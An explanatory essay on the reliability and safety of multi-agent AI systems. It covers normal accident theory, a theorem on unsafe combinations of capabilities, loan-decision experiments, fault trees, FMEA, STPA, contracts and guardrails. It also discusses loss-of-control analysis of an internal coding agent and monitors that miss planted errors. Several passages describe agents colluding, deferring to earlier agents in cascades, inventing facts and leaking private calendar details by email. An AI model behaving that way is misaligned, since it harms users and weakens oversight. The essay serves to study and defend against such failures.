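As the rule predicts, the strongest single agent gained the least from a team. But the three models had the same score on a general index of capability, so a designer could not have predicted the difference from the index. The statistical model also wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three. With GPT-5.2, independent agents did worse than a single agent, as in the earlier results, but with both Gemini models they did slightly better.

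An agent that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at working with other agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test of eight models in which agents were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping each other. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative, and OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible joint result. *The Collaboration Gap* compares 32 models on mazes and reports that models that do well alone can do much worse in pairs. In programming, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports computer scientist Diyi Yang's finding that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two share the work.

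These results may soon be out of date, because developers can train models to cooperate better. When one step of a task depends on another, a better model doesn't remove that dependence. But it may leave out less when it hands over work, or find a way to divide a job that earlier models had to do in sequence, as Carlini did by hand with the Linux kernel.

Better models also change which tasks people attempt. An agent that can process one invoice reliably may next have to reconcile a whole year's accounts, and its success rate on that job could again be well below 45%. Kim and Liu's post predicted that smarter models would increase the need for teams, while the title of the later journal article emphasises that models can outgrow them. Both can be true, since a model may no longer need help with old tasks while people give teams of the same model harder ones. For any job, the company can compare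 a single agent with a team on the same budget, using a sample with known answers.

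## Can parts that are each safe make an unsafe system?

A team's success rate shows how often it finishes a job, but not what harm it does along the way. When the invoice system paid a forged invoice, the components that read, matched and paid it all met their specifications. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether such accidents are preventable, and AI researchers later joined the debate.

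### Normal accidents

In 1979, more than half the core of a nuclear reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and built a general theory on it in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any of the four alone, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse.

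Perrow blames two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly understand. In a chemical plant, for example, waste heat from one stage may warm an earlier one. The other is tight coupling, meaning that the system has little slack. Steps can't wait or change order, and substitutes are scarce, so one failure soon causes others.

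| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

Perrow considers systems with both properties prone to accidents like Three Mile Island. No part of a system is perfect, so designers add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and get past the safeguards, and tight coupling spreads the damage before the operators understand what went wrong. More safeguards don't remove the problem, because each is another part that can fail and interact with the rest. Perrow also cites Scott Sagan's argument that redundancy may do more harm than good.

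Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, not because they are common. He says that preventable failures of a single component cause far more accidents. But he thinks society should redesign, scale back or abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

Dulac and colleagues agree with much of this but not with the conclusion. They argue that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and that many others make a system simpler. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one or separate parts that don't need to interact. They can also limit damage without predicting its cause, just as lifeboats are useful whatever sinks the ship. In the invoice system, a daily limit on payments to new accounts would similarly cap the loss from a forged invoice, a misread account number or a fraud nobody has thought of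 yet.

### The high-reliability reply

Another group of researchers looked for organisations that do hazardous work with few accidents, and studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power grid management, and firefighting teams. They attributed the good safety records to a culture of reliability, extensive redundancy, learning from accidents and near misses, and leaders who gave safety the same priority as performance.

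This was partly an answer to a dilemma Perrow had described. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the problem, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both. The high-reliability researchers thought a shared culture could make it possible, because people who have absorbed the same priorities can act on their own without working against each other.

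Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, restricts how controllers hand over aircraft from one sector to another, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime and could postpone flights in bad weather. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that such organisations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

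The studies are therefore weak evidence against Perrow, but they suggest that loosening a system's coupling makes it safer. Their other advice is harder to apply to AI. A company can learn from its agents' near misses, but it can't have nearly full knowledge of a language model whose workings even its developers don't fully understand.

### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined, so it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. For example, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, describe the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow says it was not a system accident, because it resulted from large and avoidable mistakes. The theory is also hard to refute. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective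 falsifiable?* points out that a record without accidents never rules out a future one.

It is easier to test whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes a study in which Wolf estimated the complexity of oil refineries from their process units, pipes and connection points. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. This supports Perrow's theory, but Wolf's measure of complexity works only for refineries.

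Sammarco tried a more general method on a computerised lighting system. He drew the system's requirements as a network and calculated 15 measures of its structure, such as the number of independent paths through it. Thirty-two people then used simpler and more complex versions in a simulation. They found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures correlated with their ratings. So some aspects of complexity are measurable, although people's opinions of a lighting system are weak evidence about accident rates.

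Applying Wolf's method to AI agents would require accident records from many comparable systems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2025) said that few failures had been reported publicly, partly because companies fear for their reputations.

### How agent systems score

In their 2023 essay, Bianchi and colleagues judged AI systems to be complex, because nobody could interpret how deep networks reached their outputs, but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected coupling to increase as developers joined models together. Many systems now combine models, but how tightly they are coupled depends heavily on their design. The table applies some of Perrow's criteria to two ways of processing invoices.

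| Criterion | Reader, matcher and payer in a fixed sequence | Agents that message each other and share a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can results affect earlier steps? | No | Yes, through messages and the memory |
| Do many parts depend on the same thing? | Only if they use the same model | Yes, at least on the memory |
| How do people know what is happening? | From the output of each step | Largely from what the agents report |
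| Can a step wait? | Yes, until the money leaves the bank | Yes, unless another agent has already acted on the result |

The fixed sequence resembles an assembly line, and the team of agents is closer to a chemical plant. Coupling depends less on the number of agents than on what they are allowed to do. Software has slack that a reactor lacks, because it can hold an invoice overnight, switch to another model or restore yesterday's copy of a database. But an instant bank transfer removes that slack. Bianchi and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm an action to keep coupling low. Sending all payments in one batch at the end of the day would also give people time to find a mistake.

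These scores are rough judgments about one example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the fair point that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment needs to describe the relevant interactions.

### A theorem about combined capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes some of these interactions formally, using capabilities, such as searching a database or booking a flight, and rules under which certain capabilities together make another one available. A rule applies only when all its preconditions are present. In Spera's travel-booking example, an agent can book a flight only once it has both an optimised price and a visa check.

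Drawing Spera's rules as a network requires a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several points at once. In an ordinary network diagram, each arrow runs from one point to another.

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that an agent can reach from it. To compute it, one starts with the capabilities the agent has, adds the results of every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the travel example, an agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile, and reaches all twelve in five rounds. Spera calls a set safe if its closure contains nothing from a list of forbidden capabilities.

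The proof that two safe sets can form an unsafe one needs only three capabilities and one rule. In the invoice system, they could be:

- *edit*: change the bank account on a supplier's record
- *pay*: pay a supplier's invoices to the account on record
- *divert*: send the company's money to any account at all, which is forbidden

Suppose a records agent has the capability *edit*, a payment agent has the capability *pay*, and the two together make *divert* available.

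| Starting capabilities | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *edit* (records agent) | No, *pay* is missing | *edit* | Yes |
| *pay* (payment agent) | No, *edit* is missing | *pay* | Yes |
| *edit* and *pay* (both agents) | Yes | *edit*, *pay*, *divert* | No |

The records agent can't move money and the payment agent can't choose where it goes, but together they can do both without either one gaining a new permission or breaking its own rules.

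Two agents that are each safe can form an unsafe system only if some rule has more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, any forbidden capability the pair could reach would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules. One of the agents would already have that starting capability, so it could reach the forbidden one alone and would not be safe.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians and computer scientists have long known of systems that behave this way, and security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into dangerous ones. Accountants similarly hold that the person who edits supplier records should not also approve payments. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and provide a method for checking them.

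Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix the problem does not hold in the invoice example. The company could redesign the payment agent to hold any payment to a recently changed account until a person has confirmed the new details. This rule would in effect be a contract between the two components. *Divert* would then have a third precondition, the confirmation, which neither agent can supply, so the pair would be safe. The theorem does show that testing each agent separately, without considering the combination, cannot establish that the pair is safe.

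### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that is unsafe but becomes safe if any one of them is removed. *Edit* and *pay* form such a set. If the company adds an agent that writes polite reminders, the set of three capabilities is still unsafe but not minimal, because removing the reminders leaves it unsafe. Every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set. A group of agents is therefore unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, so a designer with a complete list of these sets would know which combinations to keep apart.

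In this model, adding a capability can never make an unsafe set safe. A fraud checker that blocks payments therefore can't be modeled as an added capability. The designer has to change the rules instead, for example by making the checker's clearance a precondition for every payment.

Under the definitions in Spera's paper, it is easy to decide whether a given set of capabilities is minimal and unsafe. One computes the closure of the whole set to see whether it is unsafe, then repeats the computation with each capability left out in turn to see whether the set becomes safe. A set of 20 capabilities takes 21 computations, and each is quick because the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The paper nevertheless presents a proof that this decision is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

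Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is the hard part, because there can be so many. Suppose a thief has to get past ten safeguards to steal money, and each safeguard has two weaknesses, either of which is enough to defeat it. The thief needs one weakness from each pair, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and every one is a minimal unsafe set. With 30 safeguards, there are more than a billion. Finding the smallest unsafe set can also be very hard if one capability can defeat several safeguards. The designer then has to find the fewest capabilities that defeat them all, which is a version of the set cover problem, and no known method solves that problem quickly in every case.

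Spera proposes computing the list once so that later checks are quick. But a company that only wants to know whether one proposed team is safe can pool the agents' capabilities and compute a single closure instead.

A bigger obstacle is that the closure can be computed only from rules someone has written down. It can reveal a dangerous result at the end of a long chain of known rules, even if no designer noticed it, but Perrow worried about interactions that nobody had written down. In the forged-invoice case, nobody had considered that a genuine order number and a false bank account could arrive on the same invoice.

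### How common are joint dependencies?

Spera looked for joint dependencies, meaning rules with several preconditions, in 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections. At least one appeared in 47.4% of the ToolBench records and 36.5% of the TaskBench records, or 42.6% overall. An automated procedure identified the dependencies in the ToolBench records. Two people also labelled a tenth of the sample by hand, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A replication on two other collections was still pending when the paper came out in March 2026.

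These figures show that joint dependencies are common, but a joint dependency is not itself a hazard. The matcher needs both an invoice and a purchase order, and a travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking to issue an itinerary. Many safeguards are also joint dependencies. The system is safer if the bank releases a payment only when the payer requests it and the fraud checker approves it. A joint dependency is dangerous only if it leads to a forbidden outcome and the system can supply all the preconditions. Spera did not count how often that happened, and does not claim that any of the records involved a safety incident.

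The records do show an ordinary reliability problem. When tools replied at different times, a simple planner started a step before all its inputs were ready in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. Spera's planner never did this because it is designed to wait for every precondition. With the simple planner, the invoice system could pay an invoice before the matcher has found the purchase order.

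### Does structure matter more than the components?

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (May 2026), makes a much broader claim. It argues that a system's safety depends on its interaction topology, meaning which agents see which outputs, in what order, and how the system combines the results. According to the paper, neither larger models nor better alignment (training that makes models behave as their developers intend) will solve the problem.

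The test used 5,760 made-up loan applications that covered every combination of six attributes, including credit score, income, age and visa status. Four agents assessed each application, all using the same model but with prompts that gave them different roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. In the sequential arrangement, each agent read the opinions of those before it, and the last one decided. In the parallel arrangement, the four agents worked independently, and a fifth agent, acting as a judge, decided.

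Four agents can work in 24 orders. The researchers tested all 24 with two Llama models and eight of them with a Qwen model. The number in each model name below is its parameter count in billions, a rough measure of size.

| Share of applications approved | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, strictest order | 36.4% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Sequential, most lenient order | 95.4% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
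| Parallel, with a judge | 98.3% | 81.7% | – |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives narrower ranges for both Llama models. Even the narrower ranges are large, given that the agents, their instructions and the applications stayed the same. Starting with the risk manager generally led to fewer approvals, and starting with the data scientist led to more. A bank that tested each agent alone would not have found this effect.

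Bajaj and colleagues also report information cascades, in which later agents go along with an early judgment whether or not it is right. Agents using the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while those using the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. Agreement alone is weak evidence of a cascade, since good judges should agree on clear cases. But with the 70B model, the approval rate varied by 21.7 percentage points depending on the agents' order, so at least a fifth of applicants would have received a different decision in another order. If the agents almost always agreed within each run, many of them must have been following the first agent.

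The wording one agent used when handing over to the next also affected decisions. When an agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable", risk managers later in the chain tended to treat this as a warning, and denials were 23% higher than when the same data was described neutrally.

The third failure, called functional collapse, occurs when a system looks fair because it no longer performs its task. With the small model, the parallel arrangement approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and 100% of the rest. Differences between demographic groups almost disappear when nearly everyone gets a loan, but the lender learns little about who is likely to repay.

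### What the loan experiments support

The experiments are good evidence that structure matters, but much weaker evidence that it matters more than the quality of the components. Bajaj and colleagues write that larger models make the effect of ordering stronger, but in their results the gap between the strictest and most lenient orders shrank from 59 percentage points with the 3B model to about 21 with the larger ones. Functional collapse happened only with the 3B model. In the same parallel arrangement, the 70B model approved 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high scores, so a better component prevented the failure.

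Changing the model sometimes had a larger effect than changing the structure. In the parallel arrangement, replacing the 3B model with the 70B model lowered approvals by 16.6 percentage points. With the 70B model, switching from the average sequential order to the parallel arrangement lowered them by only 1.4 points. Cascades were the only failure that got worse as models got larger, so they deserve the most attention as models improve.

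The experiments did not test alignment, because the researchers never varied it. Identical agents can share a weakness, such as giving too much weight to the opinions they read first. That weakness could contribute to different outcomes when the order of opinions changes, although the researchers argue that identical agents can't be responsible for the difference. If developers improved the component itself, by training the model to assess the evidence before considering other agents' views, the order might matter much less.

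Approval rates are also an indirect measure of safety. A change from 72% to 93% shows that the system is unstable, but not which decisions were right. The applications were synthetic and the models date from 2024, so effect sizes may be quite different in current systems.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* cites *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) in support. That paper's hypothesis is that even perfectly aligned agents can't prevent system-level failures when feedback, structure and collective incentives "dominate behavior". This is plausible, but largely because it assumes that the agents' own qualities have little influence. A more modest claim has better support. *EAIR* (2026), which classifies the risks that arise where agents interact in companies, cites a study of fifteen such risks, including collusion, conformity and deference to authority. According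 to that study, they occur with some regularity, and safeguards on individual agents don't prevent them.

A designer can act on this without deciding whether structure or components matter more. In the invoice system, the fraud checker could record its verdict before it receives the matcher's decision. The matcher's approval then can't influence that verdict, and any disagreement between them is visible to the clerk who has to resolve it.

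## How are failures between components found and contained?

Engineers in older industries check a system's design for dangerous failures before the system runs. They can start from an accident they want to prevent, from each part in turn, or from the decisions that control the system. Each starting point reveals different problems in the invoice system.

### Working back from an accident

A fault tree starts with a failure of the whole system, called the top event, and works back to its causes. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) calls the causes at the bottom of the tree basic events. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate requires all the causes below it to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one.

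Suppose the top event is that the company pays money into the wrong account. A wrong account number must reach the payer, and the fraud checker must miss it. The wrong number can come from a misread invoice or a forged one, so the tree is

wrong payment = (misread OR forged) AND missed

A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two such sets. In one, the reader misreads the account number and the checker misses the error. In the other, the number is forged and the checker misses the forgery. Suppose the reader misreads the number on one invoice in 1,000, one invoice in 10,000 has a forged number, and the checker misses 5% of wrong numbers. If these events are independent, the company pays the wrong account on about (0.001 + 0.0001) × 0.05 = 0.0055% of invoices, or one in 18,000. The checker's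 failure is in both cut sets, so halving its miss rate would halve the risk from both causes.

The result is only as accurate as the figures for the basic events. The 5% figure is doubtful because a forger who has studied the checker will get past it more often than a random misreading does.

The tree also leaves out any cause that the analyst didn't think of. If a forged letter persuades the company to change the account number on file, the forger's next invoice will match the file and the checker will correctly let it through. An analyst can add the letter to the tree as a basic event, but looking for broken parts gives them little reason to think of it. Fault trees are also useful after an accident. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) presents algorithms that use a tree to work out which events caused a particular failure.

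### Working forward from each part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing every component, then the ways each can fail and the consequences of each failure.

| Component | Failure | Effect | How the company would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Misreads the amount | Matcher rejects a genuine invoice | A clerk sees the rejection |
| Matcher | Approves an invoice twice | Company pays twice | Supplier's statement, perhaps weeks later |
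| Payer | Loses the bank's confirmation | Payer may send the money again | Bank statement |
| Fraud checker | Approves everything | Forged invoices get through | Possibly not until a supplier complains |

The analyst then ranks the failures, usually by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. The method covers parts that nobody suspects, which a fault tree can omit. But it considers failures one at a time, so it can miss harmful combinations, and it leaves out cases where a component does its job correctly in the wrong circumstances.

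Analysts can catch some failures between components by giving interfaces their own rows in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a version of FMEA for AI that covers tools, data and communication between agents. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part appears to have failed. A row for outdated documents would reveal the problem, but someone still has to think of including it.

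In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used FMEA's severity ratings to sort warnings from an early version of an auditing system as it ran on synthetic documents, some with planted errors. Their rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automated tracking and left 243 for people to investigate. The monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because known defects in the connections between stages obscured the difference. In a system like this, the connections need repair before anyone can measure how well it does the task.

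### Looking for unsafe actions

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. In the invoice system, the fraud checker can hold payments to a supplier, and the accounts manager can overrule it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives four ways a control action can be unsafe.

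| Problem with the action | Example: a hold on payments to one supplier |
|---|---|
| It is missing | There is no hold after someone changes the supplier's account number |
| It causes harm | The hold delays a genuine bill until the supplier stops deliveries |
| It comes at the wrong time | The hold begins after the money has left |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The hold ends before anyone has confirmed the new account |

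The last step is to ask how each could happen. The hold might be missing because the checker has crashed, which FMEA would also find. It might also be missing because a working checker compared the invoice with a file that already contained the forger's account number. The analysis then leads to a rule that payments are held after any change of account number until a person has called the supplier on a previously known phone number.

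*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, Netherlands, to show why such an analysis is necessary. During a restart, an unexpected reaction produced gas. An automatic protection system closed a discharge route to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded.

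Leveson also describes a comparison at a fertilizer plant between STPA and HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. Before the plant began operating, an expert team analysed part of it with HAZOP and recommended 436 actions, but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then analysed the same design and found the problem, with less than half as many people and in less than half the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one plant, and the comparison did not include fault trees or FMEA. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist.

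STPA can also produce more work than a company can handle. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that lead to losses. STPA is a worst-case analysis that doesn't estimate probabilities, so the company needs other evidence to decide which scenarios to address first.

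### STPA on AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that can list calendar events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague the reason. Each tool works correctly, but together they expose private information.

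Doshi and colleagues derived a rule from this loss: no email may contain event details that are private from its recipient. They propose that software outside the agent intercept every tool call. Depending on the rules, it would block the call, let it through or ask the user, and it could also require a further step, such as notifying everyone at a meeting that has moved. They tested a formal model of the design with Alloy, a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length for violations. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. This result applies to the model, and a real version would also need reliable labels showing which data is private.

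*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent that an AI company uses internally, based on public documents from several developers. One unsafe action it identifies is telling the agent to stop only after it has done damage. This can happen without a fault in any component, because the warning may wait in a queue or the company's procedure for deciding to stop the agent may take too long.

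Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for gradual changes that STPA can miss. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change could be reasonable, but together they would weaken the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues note that other analysts might find different hazards, and that they have not confirmed that the hazards they found occur in practice.

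Even the tools that perform these analyses can be unsafe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a system that uses a language model for safety analysis. The hazards include emailing a report while validation errors remain unresolved.

### Promises that fit together

Contracts are a more formal way to find gaps between components. Each component has a contract that guarantees something about its output, provided that its input meets a stated condition. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the guarantee about one component's output becomes the assumption about the next one's input.

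| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The scan is complete and legible | The record matches the invoice |
| Matcher | The record matches the invoice | Every approved invoice has the agreed amount and the supplier's account on file |
| Payer | The invoice has the agreed amount and the supplier's account on file | The payer sends that amount to that account exactly once |

Together, these contracts guarantee that if the scan is complete and legible, any payment is for the agreed amount and is sent only once, to the account on file. The original matcher didn't check the account, so the payer would have relied on something that no component guaranteed. Comparing the contracts reveals this gap without the need for a forged invoice or even a working system. It also shows that no component guarantees that the account on file belongs to the supplier.

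*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the formal condition. If M is the set of everything a component can do, A the set of behaviours in which its assumption holds, and G the set in which its guarantee holds, the component satisfies its contract when

M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

A component's contract requires its guarantee to hold whenever its assumption holds. If the assumption is false, the component satisfies the contract whatever it does. For example, a matcher whose contract assumes intact records could approve a garbled one without violating that contract, so someone has to check the assumptions while the system runs.

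This reasoning works well for a program that adds up invoices, but a language model usually meets a guarantee only some of the time. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a probability to each guarantee. These probabilities can be multiplied along the chain, as in Lusser's law, if each one is the probability that a guarantee holds when the earlier ones have held. Otherwise, adding the error rates still gives an upper limit on the chance of failure, but for four components that each meet their guarantee 75% of the time, that limit is 100%, so the sum provides no guarantee.

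*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gets a better guarantee by also measuring how often components succeed together, then calculating the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. For one system with four stages, the guaranteed reliability was about 25% with ten such statistics and 41% with fourteen. A reliability of 41% is too low for paying invoices, but the guarantee doesn't assume that components fail independently.

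They also found that in 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another, two copies of the same model both failed in 90% of the cases where either failed. Multiplying the copies' reliabilities, as if they failed independently, would therefore underestimate the reliability of a chain in which both must succeed. The same assumption would greatly overestimate the reliability of a system that uses one copy to back up the other.

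A statistical guarantee also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the company replaces its reader with one that makes just as many mistakes but different ones. The matcher's error rate could change even if the matcher is unchanged, and its old guarantee would no longer be reliable. Bensalem and colleagues list changing conditions and systems with several agents among the problems their approach has yet to solve.

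Promises written in plain language are even harder to check. A company might want an agent to answer a supplier's complaint helpfully without admitting liability. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that a contract accept a class of outcomes, including the agent declining to answer or referring the matter to a person. Someone then has to decide whether a particular reply belongs to that class. If another model decides, its mistakes weaken the guarantee.

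One solution is to limit guarantees to actions that ordinary software can check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* applies contracts, such as a refund limit, to an agent's tool calls. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how engineers can prove guarantees for separate modules and their tools, then combine them into guarantees that hold for every agent. The proofs still depend on outside conditions, such as a payment provider's access policy. If that policy changes, engineers can trace which contracts relied on it.

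### What 150 incidents reveal

Analysis on paper can miss failures that occur in real use. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examined 150 incidents, 97 from public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or triggered an alert to on-call staff. The study excluded outside causes, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had made them worse. It sorted the incidents into 23 kinds of failure, grouped by the boundary where the failure began.

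| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 38 | The search index no longer matches the data or the model that uses it |
| Generating text | 31 | The model invents facts after receiving irrelevant material |
| Using tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up the rest of the system |
| Coordinating steps | 28 | The system retries endlessly or gets stuck |
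| Connecting components | 24 | A component misinterprets another's type of data |

In one case, a scheduled job changed the model that indexed documents but not the one that processed users' questions. The system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. In about half of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. Such failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

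These counts don't show how often such systems fail, because nobody recorded how many tasks they completed without trouble. The open-source cases also came mainly from two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex.

Paul and Nandy tested defences by building a system with six components and introducing a fault for each of the 23 kinds of failure. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each defence.

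A circuit breaker stops requests to a component that keeps failing, in this case after five failures in 30 seconds, and returns a prepared fallback response instead. It reduced the average number of components each failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Quality gates check one component's output before the next uses it, and they caught 73% of silent failures. Isolation gives each component its own memory, connections and request limits, so a busy tool can't use up resources that other components need. It reduced the share of simultaneous requests affected by a failure from 78% to 28%.

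With three or more defences, the average recovery time fell by 71%, from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes. Faster recovery reduces downtime but not the number of failures. A system that broke down once a week would be down for about 7 hours a year instead of 25, but if each breakdown sent one payment to the wrong account, there would still be 52 wrong payments. Some defences do prevent failures. Typed interfaces, which reject data that doesn't have the specified form, eliminated 92% of the failures in connections between components.

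The 71% also comes from a comparison with a weak baseline. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their baseline had only unstructured monitoring, whereas many companies already use automatic retries. The recovery times are hard to compare with those in the incidents. Saving 20 minutes makes little difference when nobody notices a failure for four days, so a gate that catches the failure early could help more than faster repairs.

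Paul and Nandy conclude that the "failure surface grows faster than linearly" as systems become more complex, but they tested only one size of system, so they have no data to support this. The claim is plausible for agents that all communicate with each other, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. In a simple chain, however, each new component adds only one connection. Testing the claim would require failure rates from systems of many sizes and records of how much people used them.

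### Limiting what a component can do

A designer can also limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted. In the invoice system, a short program between the AI components and the bank could reject any payment that exceeds the purchase order, repeats an earlier payment, goes to an unconfirmed account or breaks a daily limit. The program doesn't need to interpret invoices, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a language model. But it can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly, and it relies on a correct list of confirmed accounts.

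Giving each component its own permissions provides further protection, although two components may still be able to do together what neither can do alone. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes limiting each agent to a stated set of skills, so that an agent assigned to analyse data can't make payments even if it can reach the payment software.

A typed interface would prevent confusion over whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March by requiring the year, month and day in a fixed order. It would not catch the reader's mistake of turning 1.250 euros, meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty, into one euro and twenty-five cents, because both are valid amounts. Catching that mistake requires a check on meaning, such as comparing the amount with the purchase order.

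In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose guardrails that are separate from the AI model controlling the robot. A monitoring layer assesses risks in what the robot perceives, plans and does. One gate can then reject a dangerous plan and request a new one, while another blocks or changes unsafe movements. They argue that a robot needs both gates because a filter on movements can prevent a collision but can't tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A model that understands the situation reacts too slowly to prevent a collision.

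An alternative is to train the robot's model to behave safely. Kim, Chen and colleagues agree that training improves typical behaviour, but object that training alone leaves nothing to stop a dangerous action when the model makes a mistake. This is a strong argument for a separate gate on actions that could injure someone. It is weaker when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, since the company may not need a guarantee.

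Guardrails also have drawbacks. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) note that many checks rely on models that make mistakes themselves, and that several layers can slow a system down and frustrate its users. Their design uses a second model to monitor conversations, including in autism therapy at home, and to block or redirect unsuitable replies. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because rules such as "be empathetic" are hard to turn into exact tests.

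In Paul and Nandy's system, quality gates added a median of 120 milliseconds per request, and isolation increased peak memory use by 18%. The delay hardly matters when processing an invoice, but a robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 12 centimetres in that time. A circuit breaker can also remove a safeguard during its 30-second pause. If the fallback for an unavailable fraud checker is to approve payments, the system keeps running but approves them without a fraud check.

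Rollback, which restores an earlier state, can repair some damage after the other defences fail. If a forger has changed a supplier's account number, restoring yesterday's supplier file removes the false number but doesn't recover money already sent to it. Irreversible actions should therefore come as late as possible, after the checks have finished.

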